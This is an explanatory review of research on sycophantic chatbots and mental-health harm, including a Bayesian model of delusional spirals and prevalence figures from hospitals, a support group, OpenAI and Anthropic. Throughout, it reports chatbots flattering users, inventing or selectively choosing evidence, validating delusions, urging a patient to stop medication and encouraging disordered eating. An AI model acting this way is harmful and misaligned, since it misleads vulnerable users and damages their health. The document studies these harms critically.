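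1. The user states an opinion, at random but in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing toward the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π, its rate of sycophancy, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and invents it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
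4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Evidence of danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous (3/5) as if they are safe (2/5), so each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. If *n* is the number of reports for the false claim minus the number against it,

odds that vaccines are dangerous = 1.5ⁿ.

Chandra and colleagues call it a delusional spiral when her confidence in the false claim rises over the conversation. They call the spiral catastrophic if she reaches 99% confidence within 100 rounds. That requires *n* = 12, because 99% confidence means odds of 99 to 1, and 1.5¹¹ is about 86 while 1.5¹² is about 130.

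The chatbot in this model isn't trying to persuade her of anything, and it supports a true opinion as readily as a false one. The danger comes from the feedback. If *p* is her current belief in the false claim, the chance that the next report supports that claim is

π*p* + 0.4(1 − π).

An impartial chatbot has a 40% chance of supporting the false claim whatever the user believes, and the evidence tends to lead her to the truth. With π at 0.5, the chance is 45% while she is undecided, 50% once she is 60% sure of the false claim and 65% once she is 90% sure. One misleading report takes an undecided user to 60%. After a second, the chatbot is more likely to support the false claim than the true one, and her belief in the false claim tends to keep growing.

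Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of π, from 0 to 1. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot (π = 0), though an unlucky run of evidence could still cause one. They were significantly more common at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 they occurred in half of all conversations. When π = 1, no real evidence reaches the user, so she becomes certain of whichever side her early opinions happened to favor. For π = 0.5, the formula above implies a rate of roughly 30%.

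They also simulated a chatbot that invented reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused fewer catastrophic spirals than the sycophantic one at every value of π above zero, so in the model, sycophancy causes harm beyond that of false information.

### A chatbot that can't lie

One remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing evidence while still letting it choose which true item to report. This made spirals less common in the simulations, because in 36% of rounds both items pointed toward the truth and the chatbot had nothing to support the false claim. In the other 64%, at least one true item favored the false claim. A user worried about vaccines could hear about a real allergic reaction but not about the study that found no link to autism.

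The simulations gave the chatbot only two facts to choose from in each round, which probably makes the remedy look more effective than it is. With ten facts, at least one would favor the false claim in more than 99% of rounds, and real chatbots have far more than ten available on most subjects.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show experimentally how true but selected examples affect people. They asked 557 participants to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was any three even numbers, but people often guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them further examples. For someone who has guessed "up by two", 8-10-12 fits both the guess and the real rule, so it can't reveal the mistake. An example like 2-8-14 can, because it fits only the real rule.

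Among people who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those using GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about which examples to give. The GPT-5.1 group's confidence in their guesses rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale, while the random group's fell by 56.8. The ordinary chatbot therefore mainly left wrong guesses unchallenged. Among people using a version instructed to make them feel intelligent and correct, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than praise. This was a five-minute puzzle with nothing at stake, which limits what it can show about someone like Brooks.

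### A user who has been warned

The other remedy is to tell the user about sycophancy. The warned user in the model knows how a sycophantic chatbot picks its reports but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic, so she estimates that frequency, π, together with *H*. If the reports keep agreeing with her opinions, she concludes that the chatbot is unreliable, discounts what it tells her and stays near 50%.

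Catastrophic spirals were far rarer among users who had been warned about flattery. The trade publication PPC Land notes that the chart for warned users runs only to 1.5%, compared with 60% for unwarned users. Even so, the rate for warned users was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when the chatbot flattered 10% to 50% of the time (π from 0.1 to 0.5). A careful user can easily catch a chatbot that flatters constantly. But one that flatters only some of the time also passes on real evidence, so she is right to give it some weight, and she occasionally mistakes a run of flattery for evidence.

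Combining the remedies did not eliminate spirals either. A truthful chatbot misled warned users more than one that made things up, probably because flattery leaves fewer statistical signs when the chatbot selects true facts than when it invents them. Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even if the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

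Their conclusion that a warning is "not a complete cure" is correct but understates its effect, because in the model a warning nearly solves the problem. If a Bayesian reasoner has an accurate picture of how the chatbot behaves, being 99% sure means being wrong about 1% of the time. Whatever the chatbot does, a warned user can't reach 99% confidence in the false claim in much more than 1% of conversations, averaged over the values of π she considers possible. That is close to a careful person's ordinary error rate.

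A real warning would do much less, because it can't tell people exactly what strategy the chatbot follows or give them the patience to recalculate after every reply. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept spiraling. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people noticed sycophancy and didn't mind it. One person described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

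### How well the premises hold up

The unwarned user is a careful reasoner only in that she applies Bayes' rule perfectly. She is certain from the start that the chatbot is impartial, so even a hundred rounds of agreement can't change her mind about that, whereas most careful people would eventually wonder whether it was.

Some human failings are protective, so real people may be less vulnerable than this ideal reasoner, contrary to what Chandra and colleagues argue. People get bored, forget what the chatbot told them or hold their opinions too stubbornly for twelve reports to change them. When Naveed and Fain had participants discuss policy questions with their four versions, the flattering ones did not significantly affect how often people changed their opinions. Those conversations lasted at most seven turns per topic, so they are weak evidence about a conversation lasting weeks.

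The realistic value of π is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50% to 70%, based on tests of several leading models by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that those tests found sycophantic behavior in 58.2% of cases, but that models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. Neither figure measures π exactly, but the lower one is closer to the harm in question. The difference matters because, when π is below about 17%, false reports never outnumber true ones on average, however convinced the user is. Spirals would still be more common than with an impartial chatbot, but they would no longer be self-reinforcing. The logs that Moore and colleagues collected show that some people's chatbots are clearly much more agreeable than this.

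The feedback itself has better support. *The Dynamics of Delusion* analyzed 19 users' chat logs and found a pattern consistent with user and chatbot amplifying each other's false beliefs. The users had a strong immediate influence, while the chatbot did more to keep the delusion going over time. Because the study looked at conversations that had already become delusional, it can't show how often such feedback starts.

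In the model, the user learns about *H* only from the chatbot, but Brooks also had friends, a brother, the experts who didn't reply and eventually Gemini. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, 2026) presents a later model that includes outside evidence, in which reliable information can break the loop if the user verifies it. This fits how Brooks recovered, although his family's doubts did not have the same effect on Irwin.

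Real delusions also seldom involve just one yes-or-no question. In Brooks's story, each new claim changed what counted as evidence for the others. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* points out that the model describes a possible mechanism but not how often it operates. Multiplying the simulated rates by the number of ChatGPT users would not give that frequency, because nobody knows how many users have a conversation like the simulated one.

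### Adding strain and hope

The user in Chandra and colleagues' model is never lonely or exhausted, and she has nothing to gain from the answer. The model could include strain and motive in several ways. The extension below uses invented numbers, and nobody has tested it on people.

A person who hopes a claim is true may bring it up more often than her belief in it would suggest. In the original model, an undecided user states the false claim half the time, so with π at 0.5 that claim gets 45% of the early support. Suppose she always states it because she wants to talk about it. The chatbot responds to what she says, so the claim gets 70% of the support from the first round, even while she still has doubts. On average, she would then reach 99% certainty in about 30 rounds.

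Hope could also affect how much weight the user gives to each reply. Suppose she starts with odds of 1 to 9 and gets five agreeing replies and five disagreeing ones, each worth a factor of two. If she treats them equally, she stays at 10%. If she gives the unwelcome replies half their proper weight, each divides her odds by only √2, and she ends at about 39% even though the evidence is balanced. Bob, the patient who told Isham and colleagues that he didn't want his belief to be false, may have been doing something similar.

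A breakup could matter even without any such hope. In the model's terms, losing a confidant removes outside evidence, and sleepless nights add rounds of conversation. Loneliness might also make flattery harder to refuse, even for a user who already knows what a warning would say. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user who wrote that sycophantic manipulation "is not beneficial to you" but that "out of loneliness, you begin accepting it".

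## The kinds of harm, and what "AI psychosis" names

Chandra and colleagues' model includes only one harm, which is that the user becomes sure of something false. Real users also become manic, dependent on the chatbot, more depressed or suicidal, and some never believe anything strange. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) lists 22 kinds of risk and harm found in 32 conceptual articles. The list mixes illnesses such as psychosis with false answers, privacy problems and weak regulation. The last three are possible causes of harm, since a false answer does nothing to a user who ignores it. The strongest evidence is for a harm that isn't psychiatric. In experiments, people did worse on cognitive and academic tasks after handing earlier ones to a chatbot.

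### Delusions and mania

In one published case, a 26-year-old woman came to believe that she was communicating with a dead relative after about two sleepless nights of intensive chatbot use. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) lists her alongside a 60-year-old man who developed paranoia from bromide poisoning. He had replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after getting false medical information from a chatbot. Both patients had used a chatbot and lost touch with reality, but the man's illness did not depend on a chatbot validating his beliefs. A doctor who learns that such a patient used a chatbot still has to check for poisoning, drugs and physical disease.

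Some experiences near this boundary are not illnesses. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who report a "spiritual awakening", which can badly unsettle them although psychiatrists don't recognize it as a mental illness. Many of the spiralists Lopez found probably had this kind of experience.

Irwin's doctors diagnosed mania, a state of abnormally high energy. Mania is easy to mistake for schizophrenia or a purely delusional illness because a grand theory about physics is more noticeable than a change in energy or sleep. The mistake matters because the usual long-term treatments differ.

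*When the market asks no price* summarizes four ways a chatbot might contribute to mania, as proposed by the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard. The chatbot could reinforce the elated mood, keep pace with racing thoughts, encourage new projects and reduce the user's sleep. None of these requires the chatbot to endorse anything false. A chatbot that helped someone draft sensible business plans until dawn could make a manic episode worse, and a safety test that checked only whether the chatbot endorsed delusions would not detect this harm.

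### Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that displaces other relationships or is hard to stop. Neuroscience News reports that researchers analyzed 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or worried that they might be. The researchers found three main patterns: role play in fantasy worlds, attachment to the chatbot as a friend or partner, and endless question-and-answer sessions. One user wondered "why humanity refused me the kindness that a robot was offering me". Being unable to stop asking factual questions may also be a problem, but it isn't necessarily an emotional one.

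Dependence is the harm most easily confused with ordinary heavy use, and the available questionnaires don't separate the two well. Many borrow their questions from scales for smartphone or social media addiction, and Diel and colleagues found no clinically validated measure. One survey in their review classed 76% of 1,000 users as lightly to moderately dependent, which probably counts many harmless habits as dependence. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* treats dependence as a possible behavioral addiction, but to establish that, researchers would need to show craving, withdrawal and continued use despite harm in people clinicians had examined.

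Depression or anxiety may also be the underlying problem. Diel and colleagues describe a study of 3,843 adolescents in which these symptoms predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later symptoms.

*Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026), the main review of harms outside psychosis, accepts that chatbots can improve mood and reduce loneliness in the short term, and that some Replika users say the product eased their suicidal thoughts. It also cites a national randomized trial in which a chatbot fine-tuned by experts reduced depression, anxiety and the risk of eating disorders. Maurich Novelli and colleagues worry that over months or years, people who get used to a companion that is always available and never needs anything back may find human relationships harder work. They call this "asymmetric coregulation" and present it as an untested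 hypothesis.

Different users probably run different risks. A chatbot that agrees with a paranoid or manic user may strengthen their convictions, while its constant availability may make an anxious user who keeps seeking reassurance ruminate more. A lonely user may come to rely on the chatbot and dread any change to it. Users described something like grief when Replika removed a companionship feature, and again when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o.

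Maurich Novelli and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should be a tool and not a companion. That is a sensible precaution, but their evidence doesn't clearly separate helpful tools from harmful companions. Some of the short-term benefits they accept come from companion products such as Replika, and they warn that purely practical use can also lead to dependence.

### Depression, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts

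Depression is a persistent low mood or loss of interest, usually with changes in sleep, appetite or concentration. Abesadze and colleagues cite a case series of three autistic chatbot users, one of whom had severe depression and panic attacks, self-harmed and withdrew from other people. Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026) report in *The Parallel Consultation* that more frequent AI use was associated with about a 30% greater risk of moderate depression in a survey of 20,847 American adults. Such a survey can't show whether the AI use or the depression came first.

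Grief can look much the same. After the companion app Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who compared the loss to the death of a loved one. Some tried to recreate their companion in another chatbot. Low mood in the weeks after such a loss could be mourning, which usually eases on its own but can turn into depression.

An eating disorder is a lasting disturbance of eating that damages health, often with a preoccupation with weight or body shape. Abesadze and colleagues describe a chatbot persona, presented as a coach, that encouraged adolescents to severely restrict their food. About 14,000 users had engaged with it, but nobody knows how many changed how they ate. Sycophancy only partly explains this case, because the persona itself promoted disordered eating. Loss of appetite in another illness can resemble an eating disorder. Irwin and Brooks both ate too little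 during their crises, but neither seems to have been trying to lose weight.

Suicidal thoughts range from a passing wish to be dead to a definite plan, and suicidal acts include attempts as well as deaths. Clinicians distinguish suicidal acts from self-harm without intent to die and from dangerous acts that follow from a delusion. Another of the three autistic users died by suicide after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot. Torres could have died if he had acted on ChatGPT's answer about flying, but he was asking whether he would survive. Both kinds of danger are urgent, and a safeguard that screens only for despair could miss someone who is elated and believes he can't be hurt.

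### The dispute over the label

Østergaard raised the possibility of chatbot-related delusions in 2023, before there were cases to study. He thought chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis because the conversations feel so realistic and the technology is obscure enough to invite suspicion. In one of his hypothetical examples, a person corresponds with a chatbot all night and then emails Al Gore a plan to save the planet. Brooks did something similar two years later when he sent warnings to the National Security Agency.

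By then the press was using "AI psychosis" for a wide range of events. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues analyzed 20 media reports for a March 2026 review in The Lancet Psychiatry. They prefer the term "artificial intelligence-associated delusions", which begins the review's title as DIGIT gives it. The term describes the symptom in the reports, and "associated" leaves open whether AI caused it.

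Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* lists hallucinations and disorganized thought as other typical symptoms of psychosis, but they appear far less often than delusions in accounts of chatbot cases. This is a good reason to prefer the narrower term, though press reports are weak evidence that the other symptoms were absent, because a reporter can see from a transcript what someone believed but not whether they were hearing voices. Psychiatrists also diagnose psychotic disorders in people who have only delusions, so "AI psychosis" can be accurate for some cases even though it is a poor name for the whole group.

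A new label may also be unnecessary if existing diagnoses fit these cases. The blogger Bryan Lehrer, in *What is 'AI Psychosis'?*, suggests that the most relevant is probably delusional disorder, in which delusions last at least a month without other prominent psychotic symptoms. Torres's belief in a simulated universe lasted a week and Brooks's mathematical work lasted three, both too short for that diagnosis. If those were delusions, brief psychotic disorder, which lasts less than a month, would be closer.

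Doctors' diagnoses vary more than this suggests. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) identified 28 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center whose chatbot use had worsened a psychosis. Seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, seven had schizophrenia and none had delusional disorder. The most common diagnosis, in eight patients, was unspecified psychosis. The study doesn't show that existing diagnoses fit every case, because it included only patients who already had a psychotic-disorder diagnosis. "Unspecified" may also mean that the doctors weren't sure what they were seeing.

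In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous points out that people have long had delusions that the radio or television was talking to them, and that nobody reasonable says television makes people psychotic. But he says the comparison fails in one respect, because a doctor can tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, whereas a chatbot really does reply.

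That difference is the best argument for some kind of new label. Psychiatrists already use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two closely connected people come to share, and *Technological folie à deux* applies it to users and chatbots. The comparison captures how the two reinforce each other, although a chatbot need not believe anything for this to happen. A chatbot can also interfere with treatment. Abesadze and colleagues describe a 19-year-old whose illness seemed resistant to medication while his chatbot was encouraging him not to take it. A diagnosis of "schizophrenia" or "unspecified psychosis" in a medical record would not prompt the next doctor to ask about the patient's chatbot use.

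A label would also make cases easier to count. Bergson and colleagues had to search clinical notes for words related to AI, so they could find only patients whose doctors had mentioned AI.

The popular label "AI psychosis" currently makes cases harder to count because researchers use it for different things. Kahlon and colleagues separate AI-associated psychosis from mood destabilization, but Bergson and colleagues include seven people with bipolar disorder in their group. Bergson and colleagues also exclude patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, though a newspaper might well include them. Abesadze and colleagues refer to 35 clinical cases, but these are 35 publications, including opinion articles and a survey of Chinese students.

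Clinicians could get most of the practical benefits of a new diagnosis by recording chatbot involvement next to an existing one. A separate diagnosis would need more support, such as evidence that these delusions follow a distinctive course or reliably fade when the person stops using the chatbot. No one has shown either yet. Of the 119 articles that Diel and colleagues reviewed, only seven focused on AI psychosis; six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots on simulated users.

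### Catalyst, amplifier, coauthor and object

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and Torous tried to make the discussion more precise in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026 by classifying cases according to the chatbot's role in the psychosis. The definitions below follow Bergson and colleagues and the Harvard Gazette interview with Torous. The examples are invented.

| Class | The chatbot's role | Invented example |
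|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in a person who was previously healthy | A bookkeeper with no psychiatric history asks about tides for her daughter's homework. After two weeks of praise for her questions, she is certain that she can predict earthquakes. |
| Amplifier | Worsens symptoms that the person already has | A man with schizophrenia suspects his neighbors of signaling through the wall. The chatbot agrees that the knocking has a pattern, and he stops leaving home. |
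| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story with the person over many exchanges, sometimes leading to risky action | A student wonders whether he has royal ancestors. Over a month, he and the chatbot write a family tree, a list of usurpers and a plan to confront one of them. |
| Object | Becomes the subject of the delusion | A woman believes that a chatbot is a prisoner who sends her coded messages through its punctuation. |

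The classes can overlap because they are based on different things. Catalyst and amplifier depend on the person's mental health before the chatbot was involved, coauthor on how the story developed, and object on what the delusion is about. Brooks, if he was deluded, could fit three classes: catalyst, because he had no history of mental illness; coauthor, because he built the story with ChatGPT over three weeks; and object, because he came to believe that the chatbot was sentient.

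Torous's own example of a coauthor has the same problem. In 2021 a British teenager broke into Windsor Castle intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot reinforced his claim to be an assassin and encouraged his plan. If he was already delusional when he made that claim, the chatbot was also an amplifier.

The line between catalyst and amplifier is the hardest to draw, because it depends on what would have happened without the chatbot. A UCSF article (2026) describes an intermediate possibility, in which someone would have become ill anyway but the chatbot made the illness start sooner or become more severe. In Torous's hypothetical example, a person developing schizophrenia comes to think that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Torous calls the chatbot the object, since the illness would probably continue without it. But a doctor who first met this patient in the emergency room might conclude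 that the chatbot had made a healthy person ill. Of Bergson and colleagues' 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, yet the raters classed only three as catalyst cases.

The raters agreed on the class 83.3% of the time, and a third person settled the disagreements. Some of that agreement was due to chance, because most cases ended up in one class, amplifier. If both raters used the classes in the final proportions, they would have agreed about 47% of the time by chance, which puts kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, at roughly 0.7. This is respectable, but raters can apply the definitions in similar ways and still be wrong about what would have happened without the chatbot.

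They put nobody in the coauthor class, most likely because they worked from doctors' notes, which may record that a patient had been talking to ChatGPT about a mission but seldom show who added which part of the story. The typology would probably work better as separate questions about whether there were earlier symptoms, who developed the story and whether the delusion concerns the AI. A clinician could then answer yes to more than one, and leave the one about who developed the story blank until someone had read the chat logs.

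## How often harm is recorded, and in whom

Two hospital systems, a support group and two AI companies have counted cases or warning signs. Their totals range from 28 patients at one American medical center to more than half a million ChatGPT users a week. Much of this gap exists because they counted different things.

### Cases in psychiatric records

Østergaard, who had predicted chatbot-related delusions in 2023, later looked for them in his region's psychiatric records with two colleagues, Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen. They examined 10.7 million clinical notes on the 53,974 patients who had contact with the Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region between September 1, 2022, and June 12, 2025. They searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each, generated with ChatGPT.

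The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read them independently, discussed disagreements, and judged that 38 patients had used a chatbot in a way that might have harmed their mental health. The main problem was delusions for 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for 6, and an eating disorder for 5. The other 16 fell into seven smaller groups, including mania, obsessions or compulsions, depression and anxiety. Aarhus University describes the harm as "primarily" worsened delusions in its announcement, *New research*. Delusions were the largest group but made up less than a third of the cases.

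The researchers defined potential harm broadly. They counted a patient who had asked a chatbot about suicide methods, whatever the chatbot answered, and a patient with an eating disorder who had used one to track calories. That is reasonable in a first search for warning signs, but some of the 38 patients might have been just as ill without a chatbot.

The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to benefit from using chatbots to understand their illness, talk through problems, feel less lonely or interpret their symptoms. Another 20 had used them for practical tasks. Harmful use was therefore only slightly more common in the notes than use that seemed helpful. Staff have more reason to write down a problem than a helpful chat, so the true balance may be more favorable.

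Bergson and colleagues similarly searched patient notes from December 2022 to mid-April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Clinicians there had noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The researchers kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, which left 73 people. Of these, 28 had psychosis that chatbot use had worsened, 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for something neutral, such as finding recipes.

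The 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened had a median age of 27.5, and 19 were men. The raters classed 18 as amplifier cases, six as object cases and three as catalyst cases. The remaining case did not fit any class.

Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the patients with neutral use and 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. This is plausible, but psychiatrists also tend to ask new patients more questions about recent weeks, so they have more chances to hear about a chatbot. Neutral use, such as asking for recipes, is more likely to appear in the notes of someone who has been in treatment for years.

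Probably few of the 17 patients with a first psychotic episode had been entirely well before they started using a chatbot. Of all 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 must have had one. Some may have started the medication during the episode, but 24 of the 28 also had a history of outpatient treatment.

### What 0.013% is a share of

Bergson and colleagues estimate the prevalence of "AI psychosis" at 0.013%, or about one patient in 7,700, by dividing the 28 cases by 215,712 patients. In their results, they describe these patients as people receiving mental health care, but in their discussion, they call the estimate conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, which would mean that all 215,712 had one.

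The description in the results is much more accurate. A single medical center could hardly have treated 215,712 people for psychosis in less than three and a half years. Psychiatric News also describes the figure as the total number of people who received mental health care there. An earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes searching the records for AI keywords and discarding those without a primary diagnosis of psychosis.

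The 0.013% therefore mixes two populations. Only people with psychosis could count as cases, but the total includes patients with depression, anxiety and everything else. If *s* is the share of the 215,712 who had a psychotic disorder, then

rate among patients with psychosis = 0.013% ÷ *s*.

Bergson and colleagues don't report *s*, the share of patients with psychosis. If it were 10%, the recorded rate among those patients would be 0.13%, and if it were 5%, the rate would be 0.26%, or about one patient in 385. In either case, using 0.013% as the risk for a person with psychosis would understate the recorded rate by a factor of at least ten.

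The total of 215,712 patients corresponds to 578,058 records, fewer than three per patient, while the Danish services had almost 200 notes per patient. The total may therefore include only patients whose records matched one of the search terms, often by accident. If so, the rate among everyone in mental health care would be even lower.

### How much the notes leave out

Østergaard told Aarhus University that his team had seen only "the tip of the iceberg". Most chatbot *use* certainly went unrecorded. Only 0.23% of the Danish patients had a note mentioning a chatbot, while *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys from Germany, Britain and the United States in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health. Some of those surveys included only people who already used chatbots, and the Danish records begin before ChatGPT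 existed. But even if only 5% of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, staff recorded fewer than one user in 20.

Harm is probably missing from the notes less often than chatbot use, which is missing in 19 of every 20 cases. A psychiatrist is more likely to write about a chatbot that has told a patient to stop taking medication than about one that has helped with a cover letter. The notes can't show how large the difference is.

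Neither hospital system routinely asked patients about chatbots. The Danish search would also have missed notes that mentioned only "an AI" or named a companion product such as Replika. Kahlon and colleagues point out that some patients tell a clinician that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. The number of Danish notes describing possible harm rose over time, but Østergaard thinks part of the increase happened because staff became more aware of the technology.

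### Accounts from users and their families

Psychiatric records omit people who never see a psychiatrist. Brooks's support group, the Human Line Project, has collected accounts from some of them through a form on its website. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin and colleagues analyzed the responses from August 2025 to early February 2026. After removing duplicates and responses with too little detail, they had 95 accounts from users and 90 from other people, mostly close relatives and partners.

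Raters with clinical experience found descriptions of delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts. Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 35 persecutory ones. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious (47 accounts), followed by religion (18), mystical ideas about technology (17) and a supposed scientific discovery (16). The chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102. Morrin and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain why grandiose beliefs outnumbered persecutory ones. To test that, they would need to compare these people with others whose delusions did not involve a chatbot.

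Users and their families described rather different problems.

| | Users' own accounts (95) | Accounts by others (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Grandiose beliefs | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Breakdown of a relationship | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Loss of a job | 13.7% | 20.0% |
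| Admission to a hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Suspected first mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |

Some of these gaps surely reflect who wrote the accounts. Someone in the middle of a delusion doesn't see it as one, so a family member reports it instead. All eight people described as recovered wrote their own accounts, while 24 of the 30 accounts of continuing symptoms came from others. The four reports of death by suicide necessarily came from others too.

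The form probably also explains part of the difference. Its questions for relatives included whether the person had become isolated and whether they had described the AI as conscious, and it listed isolation again among the possible harms. Hospital admission, which depends less on the writer's point of view, was almost equally common in both groups. This is some evidence that relatives were not mainly reporting the more severe cases.

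Across all 185 accounts, 32.4% mention a previous psychiatric diagnosis, but the form for relatives never asked about one. The eight relatives who mentioned a diagnosis volunteered it. The better figure is from users writing for themselves, 54.7% of whom reported a previous diagnosis. Only 8.4% reported a psychotic disorder, so most of the earlier diagnoses were of something else. The suspected first illnesses are uncertain, because the raters often disagreed about them (kappa was 0.35).

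The accounts contain little information about temporary vulnerability, and they can't show how many people had recently been through a breakup when the trouble began. Relatives weren't asked what had been happening in the person's life beforehand, and the broken relationships in the table were reported as consequences of chatbot use.

These reports can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many people had a similar experience and didn't report it. About two-thirds came from North America and about two-thirds concerned ChatGPT, which may only reflect where the group is well known and which chatbot is most popular. Press stories and the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected also drew on the Human Line Project, so they may include some of the same people. Adding the counts together could count those people more than once.

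### OpenAI's weekly estimates

AI companies can search far more conversations than any hospital or support group. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The estimate was 0.15% for explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and also 0.15% for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

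OpenAI's chief executive had recently said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, as Raicu, in *About chatbot psychosis*, notes. The estimates therefore correspond to the following numbers of people each week, as The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* also calculates:

- 0.0007 × 800 million = 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania
- 0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent
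- 0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million with signs of heightened attachment

These groups overlap, so they don't add up to almost three million people.

Bergson and colleagues still cited the 0.07% figure a year later. ChatGPT had many more users by then, but multiplying the old rate by the new total would assume that the mix of users, the model and OpenAI's methods had not changed. OpenAI called the figures initial estimates and warned that later ones might not be comparable.

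False alarms could change the psychosis figure a great deal. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some to catch a useful share of real cases, but its announcement gives no error rates. Suppose the system flags 700 people in every million and catches only half of all real cases. If it wrongly flags 5 in every 10,000 unaffected users, about 500 of the 700 are false alarms and 200 are real, so the true figure is about 400 per million, or 0.04%. If it wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000, about 600 of the 700 are real and the true figure is about 0.12%, three times as high.

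OpenAI flagged 560,000 people in a week for possible signs of psychosis or mania, but ChatGPT did not make all of them ill. At the earlier example's round figure of 30 first psychotic episodes a year per 100,000 adults, there would be 240,000 a year among 800 million people. If each episode lasted three months, about 60,000 people would be in one at any time, whether or not they used a chatbot. OpenAI's count is about nine times as high. Mania accounts for some of the difference, and most of the rest is probably established illness, milder signs and false alarms.

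OpenAI's system also misses people whose illness doesn't appear in what they type, such as a manic user drafting sensible business plans. Someone who stops using ChatGPT because they are in hospital doesn't count as an active user.

### Vulnerable users in Claude conversations

Anthropic has studied whether conversations with Claude leave users with false beliefs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read them. A small Claude model filtered out plainly irrelevant conversations, such as technical work, and a larger model rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe".

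One of the scales measured vulnerability, which meant distressing circumstances such as a mental health crisis, a major life change or isolation. This is closer to temporary vulnerability than to a lasting disposition. About one conversation in 300 was rated severe, which required badly impaired judgment or coping, as in an acute crisis or immediate danger. Anthropic puts the share with moderate vulnerability at about one in 55.

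In the moderate and severe conversations, isolation, relationship crises and other conflicts with people were the most common sources of vulnerability, ahead of mental health problems. Most users had some support, but it had gaps, such as when users had a therapist but hid their symptoms. Most of these conversations contained no explicit sign of self-harm.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what they call disempowerment, in which a user comes to hold false beliefs, adopts Claude's moral judgments or lets Claude make personal decisions. In 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300, they found a severe risk of false beliefs because Claude had confirmed a delusion or made something up. In 0.048%, or about 720 conversations, the user seemed to have come to hold a false belief. Some wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as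 a result. The false beliefs included conspiracy theories and mistaken ideas about a love interest's feelings, so many of these users were not psychotic.

Conversations with more vulnerable users more often carried a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment, and that risk more often seemed to have led to actual disempowerment. This is the largest body of evidence from real conversations for the first link in the proposed chain, that strain makes a user more receptive. But the same AI model rated both vulnerability and disempowerment from the same text. If a user writes that the intelligence services are stalking him and Claude agrees, the conversation will probably score high for both vulnerability and false beliefs, so the method itself produces some of the association.

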